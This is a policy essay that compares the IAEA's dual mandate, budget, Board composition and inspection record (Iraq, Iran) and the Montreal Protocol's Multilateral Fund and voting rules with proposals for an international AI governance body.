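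Under the Statute, the agency pays for materials, equipment and facilities for recipient countries differently, from charges to the recipients and from voluntary contributions. Today most of this money goes through the Technical Cooperation Fund. The General Conference sets a yearly target for the fund, but each government decides how much to give, and one that gives nothing does not fall into arrears.

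The division is less clear in practice. The IAEA's *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) puts the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, almost all of it from assessed contributions. All but €6 million is for running costs. The table shows how the agency planned to divide the running costs, along with the donations it was seeking for work the regular budget does not cover and the money it expected for technical cooperation.

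| Programme, 2026 (€ million) | Regular budget | Extra donations sought | Technical cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 171.4 | 40.2 | 0 |
| Nuclear safety and security | 42.8 | 61.3 | 34.1 |
| Nuclear power, fuel cycle and science | 47.7 | 22.9 | 19.3 |
| Uses in health, food, water and environment | 48.5 | 23.8 | 75.0 |
| Management of technical cooperation | 31.1 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Policy and administration | 94.6 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
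| Total | 436.1 | 159.4 | 129.1 |

Verification takes 39% of the regular running costs, by far the largest share. Assessed dues also pay for promotion. The two technical programmes, one for nuclear power and the fuel cycle and the other for health, food, water and environment, cost €127.3 million together with the management of technical cooperation, or 29% of the same budget. Including the technical cooperation money, the agency planned to spend about €256 million on promotion, one and a half times the regular budget for verification. The comparison is rough because the nuclear power programme also deals with radioactive waste.

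Some safety work depends on donors, as development work does. Nuclear security, meaning protection against theft and sabotage, receives only €7.3 million from the regular budget. The IAEA was seeking another €43 million in voluntary contributions, about 85% of the planned spending. Governments chose to protect only inspections from this reliance on donors.

At the agency's budget committee in May 2026, the Group of 77 (2026), which speaks for developing countries at the UN, objected, together with China, to the present arrangement. It wants the regular budget to reflect the equal importance of peaceful uses, safety and safeguards. It also wants the target for the Technical Cooperation Fund to change in line with the regular budget, including adjustments for inflation, and to take account of the growing number of states that draw on the fund. The group regularly asks for resources that are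 "sufficient, assured and predictable".

The demand that development funding grow in tandem with the regular budget would make any increase in inspections more expensive. If governments raised the verification budget by 10%, or €17.1 million, regular running costs would rise by 3.9%, and a development fund target of €98 million would have to rise by just under €4 million. Each additional euro for inspectors would therefore require about 22 cents more for development. Wealthy members might well accept this modest cost. A strict version of the demand for equal treatment of all three tasks would cost them much more.

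The regular budget and the Technical Cooperation Fund have recently moved together, but only because neither has grown. The regular budget is the same for 2026 as for 2025, and the agency estimates no change for 2027. The IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Fund Allocation for 2025* (2024) set the fund's target at €98 million, and the draft budget that governments discussed in May 2026 proposes the same amount for 2027. If the agency's prices rise by 3.8% in both 2026 and 2027, as it had estimated, €98 million in 2027 will buy about what €91 million bought in 2025. The agency expects total funding for technical cooperation, including donations outside the fund, to fall slightly from €129.1 million in 2026 to €128.1 million in 2027.

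The agency's income has been less steady than these plans suggest. According to the Group of 77, voluntary contributions made up 34.7% of the agency's revenue in 2025 and were 5.1% lower than the year before. The group warned that heavy reliance on donations could harm the agency's independence. WAM's *World is moving with great optimism towards peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (2026) reports that António Guterres asked members in September 2026 for predictable funding for the Technical Cooperation Fund.

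These figures fit poorly with the multitask theory, which predicts that easily counted work will crowd out safety work. At the IAEA, the countries that want projects are the ones that complain of being crowded out. One likely reason is that inspections have secure funding. Another is that a few powerful governments care a great deal about nuclear weapons in other countries, which fits Carrigan's view that regulation can take priority if political pressure favours it. The founders of an AI body could write assessed funding for safety oversight into its treaty, but they could not make powerful states care about that oversight.

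### Whether assistance helped countries build weapons

The most serious charge against the IAEA's dual mandate is that promoting nuclear technology made proliferation easier. India's 1974 nuclear explosion is an early example, though it did not involve IAEA aid. India used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s, with heavy water from the United States.

Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation from 1950 to 2000. It found that countries with more of these agreements were more likely to begin a weapons programme, and to succeed in building a bomb, even after accounting for other influences such as military disputes. The connection was strongest for countries that faced security threats. Fuhrmann's explanation is that civilian help lowers the expected cost of a bomb by giving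 a country trained people and working facilities, so a leader who later feels threatened finds the military option more tempting. He argues that even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists, adds to the risk.

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow compared the technical cooperation that countries received from the IAEA with their pursuit of nuclear weapons. They separated projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle from the rest. The fuel cycle includes uranium enrichment and spent fuel reprocessing, either of which can produce material for a bomb. Countries that received fuel-cycle help were more likely to pursue weapons. This result is more damaging to the IAEA than Fuhrmann's, because the agency had approved these projects itself. It is also more hopeful, because it suggests that the agency could reduce the danger by being strict about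 one kind of project.

That kind of assistance is now a small part of the programme. Of the €129.1 million expected for technical cooperation in 2026, the IAEA assigns €3.1 million, about 2%, to work on the fuel cycle and waste management. About 58% goes to health, food, water and the environment, including €35.2 million for human health, and another 26% goes to nuclear safety. These categories do not match Brown and Kaplow's exactly, and people can still learn a valuable skill from a small project.

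The size of such effects is easy to misjudge because weapons programmes are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country without assistance has a 0.2% chance of starting one in any year and that assistance triples it to 0.6%. Over thirty years, the chance would be about 17% with assistance and about 6% without it. Most recipients would still never start a weapons programme, so a list of peaceful recipients cannot refute the claim that assistance makes such programmes more likely. But with so few programmes to study, adding or removing a handful of cases can change a statistical estimate considerably.

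The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, also criticised the technical cooperation programme in a 2009 review. It found that Iran, Syria, Sudan and Cuba, which the United States then listed as sponsors of terrorism, had together received more than $55 million from 1997 to 2007. Neither the State Department nor the IAEA tried systematically to limit aid to them. For 97% of the 1,565 proposals that American officials screened for the years 1998 to 2006, they had only a project title to review. The officials identified 43 projects with some potential proliferation risk, and the IAEA approved 34 of these.

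The GAO's figures show weak screening but do not show that any of the money reached a weapons programme. Spread evenly, $55 million is about $1.25 million per country per year, much of which could have gone to hospitals and farms. The auditors also applied an American list of hostile governments to an agency whose Statute restricts political conditions on aid. An IAEA official could reasonably answer that Cuba was entitled to the same treatment as any other member. The lack of information is harder to defend, because nobody can judge the risk of a project from its title.

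Christoph Bluth and several other scholars challenged Fuhrmann's findings in an exchange of letters in the journal *International Security* in 2010. Their main objection was that the wish for weapons could produce the agreements instead of the other way round, since a government that already wants a bomb has reason to seek civilian help, both for the skills and as a cover. Fuhrmann partly addresses this by looking at agreements signed before a weapons programme began, but a leader can want weapons before any official programme exists. He also counts agreements, some of which led to few deliveries. Matthew Kroenig, who took part in the exchange, has argued elsewhere that the decisive kind of help is sensitive assistance, such as plants for enrichment or reprocessing.

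In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller finds that people overstate the link between nuclear energy programmes and proliferation. He accepts that a programme makes a country technically more able to build a bomb, but finds that it also has political effects that work against proliferation. Foreign governments watch the country more closely and are more likely to notice a secret weapons effort. The country also comes to depend on foreign fuel and equipment, so sanctions would hurt it more.

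Miller studies countries with energy programmes, not all countries that received some kind of help, so his results and Fuhrmann's can both be partly true. The studies give fairly good reason to think that help with enrichment or reprocessing is dangerous, but the evidence against medical and agricultural projects is much weaker. The wide range of help between these, such as research reactors and the training of nuclear engineers, remains in dispute. Such help makes a country more able to build weapons but also ties it more closely to suppliers who can object.

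### How far the dual mandate suits AI

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, reject the comparison between nuclear and AI governance because the two technologies are so different. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, treats the IAEA as a useful precedent for the World AI Cooperation Organization despite this difference, because the agency had to both promote and restrain a technology. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, observes that proposals for such an agency generally include both setting safety standards and sharing AI's benefits worldwide. Most of them therefore contain a dual mandate, whether or not their supporters use the term.

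Law and Ho (2023), in *Can a dual mandate be a model*, see similarities between present hopes and fears about AI and those of the nuclear age, and ask what the IAEA's double mission can teach. They draw on Roehrlich's history, which suggests that the offer of technology persuaded states to accept control, and on statistical studies by Fuhrmann and by Brown and Kaplow, which suggest that the offer itself added to the danger. A dual mandate would therefore suit AI only if the founders could find something valuable enough to attract members and safe enough to give away.

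Some of the technology the IAEA had to offer could not be turned into a nuclear weapon, such as radiotherapy machines for treating cancer and projects that use radiation to breed better crops. When the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006, it restricted the IAEA's technical cooperation there largely to food, agriculture, medicine, safety and other humanitarian purposes. The Council could separate these projects from the rest because they used different equipment and different specialists.

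A general-purpose AI model can't be divided this way, because a ministry that receives one for its rural clinics also receives the abilities that make it useful to an attacker. The supplier can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but a determined user may get around the refusals. If the ministry has a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, its engineers can try to train the refusals away. Fuhrmann's worry about apparently harmless help applies more strongly to such a model than to a radiotherapy machine.

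The form of access makes a large difference, however. A body could supply specialised systems that do one job, such as detecting tuberculosis in X-rays. These come closest to the IAEA's medical projects. It could also pay for access to a general model that runs on the supplier's computers. The supplier could then keep records of use and withdraw the service at once, much faster than the IAEA could recover a shipment of uranium. If the body instead supplied a model's weights, demanding their return would be meaningless once the recipient had copied them, so the body would lose the sanction that the IAEA's Statute relies on.

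Miller's argument suggests another reason to prefer access through the supplier's computers. A country that depends on a foreign service risks losing it if it breaks the rules. But many developing countries fear this dependence, and Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June 2026 gave them a practical reason to fear it. An international body could make the arrangement more acceptable if it, rather than the supplier's government, decided when to cut a country off. However, neither the company nor its government has an obvious reason to give up that decision.

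Some development work avoids the problem. About a quarter of the IAEA's technical cooperation money goes to nuclear safety, and the equivalent for AI would be training for regulators and incident responders, which adds little to a country's ability to misuse a model. But training is less attractive than the models themselves, and a government that wants an AI industry may not consider it a fair return for admitting inspectors. The IAEA's fund for all technical cooperation is also small, averaging about €0.7 million per member a year. If the nuclear bargain held, the rights and trade it opened up probably mattered more than the fund.

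Nuclear technology and frontier AI also differ in where inspectors would need to go. Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons agreed to inspections in exchange for technology, while the five nuclear-weapon states accepted no comparable duty. That made some sense for a treaty meant to stop more countries from getting the bomb. But much of the danger from frontier AI arises in the laboratories of the countries that already lead. An agreement that gave Kenya or Peru computing access in return for inspections would, for now, send inspectors to countries with little frontier AI to inspect.

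Developing countries could still usefully promise to report incidents, refuse to host developers who want to escape stricter rules, and accept checks on large data centres before they have built any. The last promise would become more valuable as computing costs fall. It also most resembles what states without nuclear weapons promised in the NPT, and those states' experience since 1970 would give developing countries good reason to ask for firmer commitments in return than Article IV contains.

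## Who decides and who inspects at the IAEA

States that accept inspections want a say over the people who order them, but the IAEA gives some states more say than others. All of its roughly 180 members vote in the General Conference, which meets once a year. Only 35 of them sit on the Board of Governors, which makes the decisions that matter most to an inspected country. The Board approves safeguards agreements and decides whether a state has broken one.

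### How a state gets a seat on the Board

Article VI of the Statute reserves some Board seats for the states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes the production of uranium and other raw materials. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten most advanced states in the world. If any of eight regions has no state among the ten, the Board adds the most advanced state from that region. In practice this produces 13 designated seats. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two years, and they cannot stand again immediately. Five of these seats go to Latin America, four each to Africa and Western Europe, three to Eastern Europe, two to the Middle East and South Asia, and one each to the Far East and to South-East Asia and the Pacific. The last two rotate among Africa, the Middle East and Asia.

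*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces this formula to the talks among twelve states that drafted the Statute in 1956. Belgium, then a major source of uranium, argued that the producers had a right to seats because there would be no agency without them. India warned that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation" in the atomic age. Thirteen years later, an American delegate acknowledged that the Board had 11 permanent members in all but name.

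There is no agreed way to measure which states are most advanced. A 1988 working group tried six ways of allocating seats, including by population, nuclear power capacity, research and financial contributions, and concluded that relying on any single factor was futile. In the 1990s an expert group came fairly close to agreeing on criteria but could not agree how to weigh them. The choice is therefore partly political. In 1977 the Board gave Africa's designated seat to Egypt instead of South Africa because of apartheid, although South Africa had the more advanced nuclear industry. An AI body with reserved seats would face the same difficulty, since ranking states by data centres would produce a different order from ranking them by leading developers or safety researchers.

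Each Board member has one vote and none has a veto. Budget decisions need two-thirds of the votes cast, and most others need a simple majority. Abstentions do not count. If all 35 members vote on a budget, 12 can block it, so the designated members could block it by voting together. They include the United States, Russia, China and India, which seldom agree, but governments still care about the power to block. Belgium said in 1985 that no reform could succeed unless it preserved the "blocking third".

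The Board has not grown at the same rate as the agency. The first three rows of the table use figures that Egypt presented in a 1983 debate.

| Year | Members | Board seats | Share of members with a seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 60 | 23 | 38% |
| 1963 | 75 | 25 | 33% |
| 1973 | 103 | 34 | 33% |
| 2026 | about 180 | 35 | 19% |

If the states without a designated seat took equal turns, each would now spend two years on the Board in every fifteen. In 1977, Pakistan and four other countries asked for more seats for Africa, the Middle East and South Asia. Pakistan complained that states in those regions waited nine years on average.

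Answering that request took 22 years of negotiation. Western governments doubted that a larger Board would work efficiently, and the United States argued that it would find consensus harder to reach. Yet in 1984, during this dispute, the Board agreed without discussion to add a designated seat for China, which was joining the agency. Mayhew's history suggests that members can make room for one powerful newcomer quite easily because nobody doubts its claim, whereas in a general expansion every region has a rival claim to the new seats.

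In 1999 the General Conference adopted an amendment that would enlarge the Board to 43 seats, 18 designated and 25 elected. It is still not in force. Two-thirds of the members, now about 120 states, must first accept it. The Board and the General Conference must also each approve, by 90% of the votes cast, a list that assigns every member to a region. Arab governments did not want Israel in the Middle East and South Asia group, and the 90% threshold gave them much of the protection they had asked for. The amendment would also raise the designated members' share of the Board from 37% to 42%, so the other members would have more seats but a smaller share of the Board. The founders of an AI body should expect their first division of seats to last for decades, even if the list of leading AI countries changes much sooner.

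### The inspectors

Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025 and checked over 1,400 facilities and other locations, and that the agency had reached conclusions about 179 states (News, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026). Inspectors spent an average of about ten days per location. If an inspector can spend 100 days a year in the field, this work takes about 140 people. The agency employs more inspectors because they also prepare visits and analyse results. The regular verification budget is roughly €12,000 per day in the field, because it also pays for laboratories, cameras, seals and analysts.

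Under Article VII of the IAEA Statute, the Director General must put competence and integrity first when recruiting staff, but must also consider how much each member state contributes to the agency and the importance of hiring from as many regions as possible. Hiring for competence conflicts with hiring from many regions because people usually learn to handle nuclear material in countries with a nuclear industry. Developing countries regularly ask for more posts, and the agency can meet part of that demand by training recruits itself. But professional staff normally leave after about seven years, and the agency then loses much of the benefit of that training. An AI body would face a worse shortage of experts because most of them work for the companies it would inspect.

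An inspected state can also reject individual inspectors without giving a reason. In 2023, Iran barred several of the most experienced inspectors assigned to it. An agency may therefore be unable to send its best specialists where it needs them most.

IAEA staff may not take instructions from governments or disclose industrial secrets. The Board discusses inspection reports in closed meetings, but the reports are hard to keep secret because so many governments receive them. AP's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) relied on anonymous diplomats for the result of a closed vote on the day it took place, and AFP regularly obtains reports on Iran before the Board has discussed them. These leaks reveal conclusions, which does little commercial harm. An AI inspectorate would handle far more valuable material, including details of how developers train and protect their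 models, so it would probably have to share its findings with members but withhold the underlying evidence. Members would then have to trust the inspectors' judgement, which is easier if the inspectors come from many countries.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty from the start and accepted safeguards. In the 1980s inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the declared material in place. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to give up any nuclear weapons programme and allowed the agency to search the whole country. Within months inspectors uncovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium, some of it in buildings at Tuwaitha that routine inspections had not covered.

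Safeguards legally also covered undeclared nuclear material, but in practice inspectors compared a government's accounts with what they found at agreed points in declared facilities. The agency could request a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used this power to look for a hidden site and had little information to justify a request.

The agency missed Iraq's programme mainly because its inspectors lacked the legal right to search for it, and its dependence on what governments chose to tell it made this worse. The inspectors had the necessary skill, since the same agency found the programme quickly once it could search, though it then had help from a defector and from member governments' intelligence services that an ordinary inspection team would not have had. Wide membership did not help, because Iraq had been inside the system for two decades and its good standing made the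 programme easier to overlook.

The agency then looked for ways to detect undeclared activities. Some methods, such as testing dust from declared facilities for traces of uranium and plutonium, needed no new agreement. For the methods that did, the Board approved a model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that adopts it must report much more, including uranium mines, research on the fuel cycle and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit other buildings at a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or with two hours' notice if they are already there. They can also take samples at places the state has not declared as nuclear.

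Agreeing on the text took six years from the discovery in Iraq, and persuading states to adopt it has taken much longer. The Protocol is voluntary, and each government brings it into force separately. It was in force in about 100 states by 2010 and in about 140 by the mid-2020s. Argentina, Brazil and Egypt had still not adopted it in 2025. Brazil and Egypt have argued that states without nuclear weapons should not take on new duties while the nuclear powers fail to disarm.

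This is close to Gilligan's idea of letting members accept different duties, and it let willing states go ahead without waiting for the rest. But a government with something to hide can decline, or accept and later stop. Iran signed the Protocol in 2003 and applied it voluntarily until 2006. It did so again from 2016 under a nuclear deal with six powers, and stopped in 2021.

### Iran's uranium traces and the Security Council

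When inspectors suspect a breach, they report to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to correct any breach it finds, and the Statute requires the Board to report the breach to all members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The agency can also suspend the state's membership rights, but only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country.

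Iran's case went through every stage. Inspectors took samples at places Iran had not declared as nuclear sites, and laboratories found uranium particles in the samples. According to AP, Iran has failed since 2019 to explain convincingly where the uranium came from and where it is now. Western officials suspect that the traces come from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003. Iran says its nuclear activities have always been peaceful.

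On 12 June 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in. The Board needed a separate resolution to report the breach to the Security Council, and did not adopt it until 9 September 2026.

| Board resolution on Iran | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025, finding non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
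| November 2025, calling for full access | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| June 2026, demanding access and information on uranium stocks | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| September 2026, reporting Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

Russia and China voted against all four resolutions. Niger joined them in the last three, according to Qazinform's *IAEA urges wider access in Iran as Tehran rejects new resolution*, AP and The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Because abstentions do not count, four votes in favour would have been enough to outweigh the three against. The designated seats guarantee Russia and China a place in the discussion but do not let them block a decision.

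Russia and China can each veto a resolution at the Security Council. The Board had previously reported Iran to the Council in February 2006. Russia and China voted for that referral, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. The agency's rules were the same in 2026, but relations between the great powers had become much worse. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the new referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

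The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal had tried to get round the veto with a mechanism called snapback. If a party to the deal reported a serious breach, the earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, so a veto could not stop their return. France, Germany and Britain started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, as the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions* explains. Russia and China say the step was unlawful, partly because the United States had abandoned the deal in 2018. They have since blocked the committee that should oversee the sanctions. By September 2026, a year after its revival, the committee had still not met, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. Snapback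 formally restored the sanctions, but governments that reject them can still decline to apply them.

The agency also lost most of its access. It withdrew its inspectors for their safety in June 2025, and Iran suspended cooperation under a new law. In September Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections. By November inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the attacks had not damaged, Grossi told the Board (IAEA, 2025). But the Cairo agreement stalled after the sanctions returned, and a second war began in February 2026. By October inspectors were working only at the Bushehr power plant.

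Before the first attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. The agency believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site but cannot verify this. Observing from a distance, it has seen no sign that Iran is rebuilding the damaged plants. On 15 November 2026, Iran's deputy foreign minister ruled out access to the plants until the war ends for good and Iran's conditions are met, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). He suspected that the agency wanted to inspect them to measure how well American weapons had worked.

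Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports Iran's claim that its non-compliance results from the attacks. This claim is weak, because the Board made its finding before the attacks and based it on the older traces. Iran's objection to inspections of bombed sites is stronger, because the governments that bombed them would learn a good deal from an inspection report, and the United States sits on the Board that receives it. An American diplomat replied that inspectors have worked in Ukraine throughout the war. But Ukraine wanted the inspectors, partly because their presence might protect its power plants.

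Inspectors in Iran had the expertise to detect tiny traces of material at undeclared sites, and the Board reached a finding despite the wide membership, though it took six years. Enforcement failed, and legal access turned out to depend on it. Iran still has a legal duty to admit inspectors, but no institution can make it do so. The use of force outside the Security Council also ended ongoing inspections. Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites* reports that just before the attacks, Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to let inspectors see it. The bombing prevented the visit, and Iran has refused one ever since.

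### Wasil's lessons for AI

Before the attacks, Wasil studied Iran's case and two cases from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to judge how well this kind of agency would suit AI. The OPCW has stronger formal rights of access than the IAEA. A member can request a "challenge inspection" of another member with as little as 12 hours' notice. But no government had requested one by the time Wasil wrote in 2024, so it is hard to know whether the power deters anyone.

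In 2021 the OPCW suspended some of Syria's membership rights over its use of chemical weapons, but Russia protected Syria from stronger measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. It imposed sanctions, and Russia had already lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council, but the organisation opened no official investigation of the allegation. Russia could veto Security Council measures against itself, so unlike Syria it did not need a powerful ally to escape serious penalties.

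Wasil still thinks such bodies are worth having. Inspectors in Iran gave governments information they could not easily have obtained or trusted from one another, and the sanctions that followed the first referral helped bring about the 2015 deal. He expects compliance with any AI agreement to vary with politics, but he thinks even a temporary agreement could give researchers enough time to learn how to control advanced systems.

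Events since 2025 make that hope look somewhat optimistic. In 2024, Wasil described the Iran deal as weakened but still under negotiation. Within a year, the deal had collapsed and inspectors had left the country. The time gained through an agreement is also less valuable if a state can use it to prepare for the agreement's end.

The veto would be a greater problem for AI than it has been for nuclear weapons. In the cases of Iraq and Iran, the Security Council was judging states without a veto. Most frontier AI developers are in the United States and China, which both have one. If an AI inspectorate found that an American or Chinese company had broken the rules, and the inspectorate's board voted to report the breach, the company's government could still block any action by the Council. The founders would need penalties that do not require the Council's approval, such as the loss of access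 to chips or markets. The United States and China would have to agree in advance to let other states use those penalties against them.

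## The Montreal Protocol and its fund for developing countries

The Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. About two dozen governments signed it in September 1987. Its main targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. The Protocol has no inspectors like the IAEA's, but its members can punish a state that stays outside by refusing to trade with it, and no great power can veto this in the Security Council.

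The Protocol now has 198 parties, including every UN member, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. It also became much stricter as it grew, for example in its limits on CFCs.

| Meeting | Limit for developed countries | Limit for developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half the 1986 level by the late 1990s | The same, ten years later |
| London, 1990 | Zero by 2000 | Zero by 2010 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Zero by 1996 | Zero by 2010 |

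This fits Gilligan's argument that reluctant states can join with lighter duties without weakening the rules for the rest.

### Later deadlines for developing countries

*Article 5*, in the Ozone Secretariat's current edition, gives later deadlines to developing countries that use less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the main CFCs and halons (chemicals for putting out fires). India and China together had about two billion people in 1990, so they could have used some 600,000 tonnes a year within this limit, roughly half of what the whole world used in the late 1980s. The ozone layer could not have recovered if their use had risen to that level and stayed there.

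Developing countries had ten years beyond the deadlines agreed in London to phase out CFCs. When developed countries brought their deadline forward to 1996, the developing countries' deadline stayed at 2010, so the gap grew to 14 years.

Later agreements divided countries into more groups. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced many CFCs and do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, the parties agreed to reduce their use. Developed countries have until 2036 to cut their use by 85%. Most developing countries had to stop increasing theirs in 2024 and must cut it by 80% by 2045. India, Pakistan and several Gulf states may keep increasing theirs until 2028, but must cut it by 85% by 2047.

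The slowest schedule has a flaw, which is that it gives countries a reason to use more before their limits begin. A country's limit depends partly on its average use in 2024, 2025 and 2026, years that were still in the future when the parties chose them. A country that uses an extra 300 tonnes in 2026 raises its average by 100 tonnes, so it may use 100 tonnes more in every year from 2028 to 2031 and 90 tonnes more in each of the next five years. An AI agreement that capped computing capacity at some future level would give governments the same reason to build as much as possible beforehand.

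Article 5 also makes compliance by developing countries "depend upon" financial help and technology from the other parties. A government that cannot comply because this help was inadequate may notify the secretariat. The other parties then cannot start proceedings against it until they have considered the matter at their next meeting. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises peaceful nuclear technology but gives developing countries no comparable protection.

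### The trade ban and the Multilateral Fund

*Article 4* of the Montreal Protocol, as published by the Ozone Secretariat, required parties to stop importing the main CFCs and halons from non-parties in 1990. The original 1987 version also barred developing-country parties from exporting them to non-parties from 1993, and provided for a ban on imported products that contained them. Duncan Brack notes that a non-party could escape these restrictions by submitting data showing that it met the same limits. The ban was meant to persuade more states to join and to stop factories moving to countries outside the treaty. Brack found that the negotiators later disagreed about which aim had mattered more.

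In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argued that the ban was central to the treaty's success. Once most of the world market was inside the treaty, staying out became expensive, and each new member raised the cost. The ban was probably less of a threat to India and China, because their large domestic markets could absorb what their factories made.

China and India held out for money and technology. In talks before the London meeting, Brazil, China, Egypt and India reported on early studies of what compliance would cost them. One delegation wanted the money to come from the World Bank's existing resources, according to the Ozone Secretariat's record of the talks. Developing countries wanted new money and got it in June 1990, when the parties created the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if India and China joined.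 China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the fund was a side payment to the states whose refusal to join would have done the most damage.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10* commits the Fund to meeting "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance, using contributions made on top of other aid. An incremental cost is the extra expense of doing without an ozone-depleting chemical. In a hypothetical case, if a refrigerator factory needs $1 million of new equipment to stop using CFCs and the new process saves it $200,000 in running costs, the Fund would cover up to $800,000. It would not cover the cost of expanding the factory, since the owner might have expanded it anyway.

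The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that governments pledged $5.14 billion from 1991 to 2025. The Fund approved $4.49 billion for projects and paid out $3.90 billion. It counts 510,094 ODP tonnes of production and consumption phased out. ODP tonnes weight each chemical by how much ozone it destroys compared with CFC-11, one of the most common CFCs. Approved funding was therefore about $8,800 per tonne. The true cost per tonne is somewhat lower, because part of the money now goes to reducing HFCs, which do not count towards the tonnage total.

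The Fund gave $3.7 billion to the larger users of the chemicals and about $350 million to countries that use small amounts. It largely avoids the multitask problem because its staff can measure their success in tonnes of chemicals removed, and removing those chemicals is also the treaty's safety goal. At the IAEA, by contrast, a successful assistance project may do nothing for safeguards.

It is harder to say how much of the reduction would have happened without the treaty. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997) that governments would have made most of the early cuts in CFCs anyway, out of self-interest. This is plausible for the rich countries that cut first, some of which had restricted CFCs in spray cans in the 1970s. It explains less well the later phase-out in poorer countries, which had asked for payment before they would join.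 Paul Newman and colleagues estimated in 2009 that about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065 if CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year. But that is an upper estimate of the treaty's effect, since governments would probably have acted before the damage became so severe.

### Decisions that need two majorities

An Executive Committee of 14 members runs the Fund. The Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee* gives seven seats to developing countries and seven to other countries, and the chair alternates between the two groups each year. If the members cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority in each group. When all 14 vote, four opponents from the same group can therefore block a proposal that the other ten members support. The Ozone Secretariat describes this as a way to stop either donors or recipients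 from dominating the Fund. *Financing environmental policies in the South*, an analysis of the Fund, calls the equal voting power "an almost revolutionary precedent" in relations between rich and poor countries. At the World Bank, by contrast, countries with larger shareholdings have more votes.

The parties use the same double majority to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. Under the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), a government must submit its proposal early enough for the secretariat to circulate it six months before the annual meeting. An adopted change, which the treaty calls an adjustment, normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice. It binds every party, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it.

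Of the 198 parties, 147 are developing countries, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025). If all parties vote, a proposal needs 132 votes, including at least 74 from developing countries and 26 from the other 51 parties.

| Developing countries in favour | Others in favour | Total in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
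| 147 | 25 | 172 (87%) | Fails |
| 147 | 26 | 173 (87%) | Passes |
| 81 | 51 | 132 (67%) | Passes |
| 80 | 51 | 131 (66%) | Fails |

In the first row, 26 developed countries block a proposal that 172 parties support. Developing countries no longer need the same protection, because they are so numerous that no proposal can reach two-thirds of a full vote without at least 81 of them, which is more than half of the group. The rule for separate majorities now mainly protects developed countries at these meetings, although it still protects both groups equally in the Fund's committee.

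The original voting rule favoured large users of the chemicals because it required the support of two-thirds of the parties, representing at least half of the parties' total consumption. The Ozone Secretariat's text of the amendment shows that the London meeting replaced the consumption condition with separate majorities of developing and developed countries. By the time India and China joined the treaty, developing countries had gained both money and a veto.

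The parties made adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018, in practice by consensus. The possibility of a vote may still have helped, since a lone objector knew the others could outvote it. Adding a new group of chemicals is slower, because it requires an amendment that each state must ratify. Ten years after the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment on HFCs, 176 of the 198 had ratified it. That is still much more progress than the IAEA has made on enlarging its Board, which has been pending since 1999.

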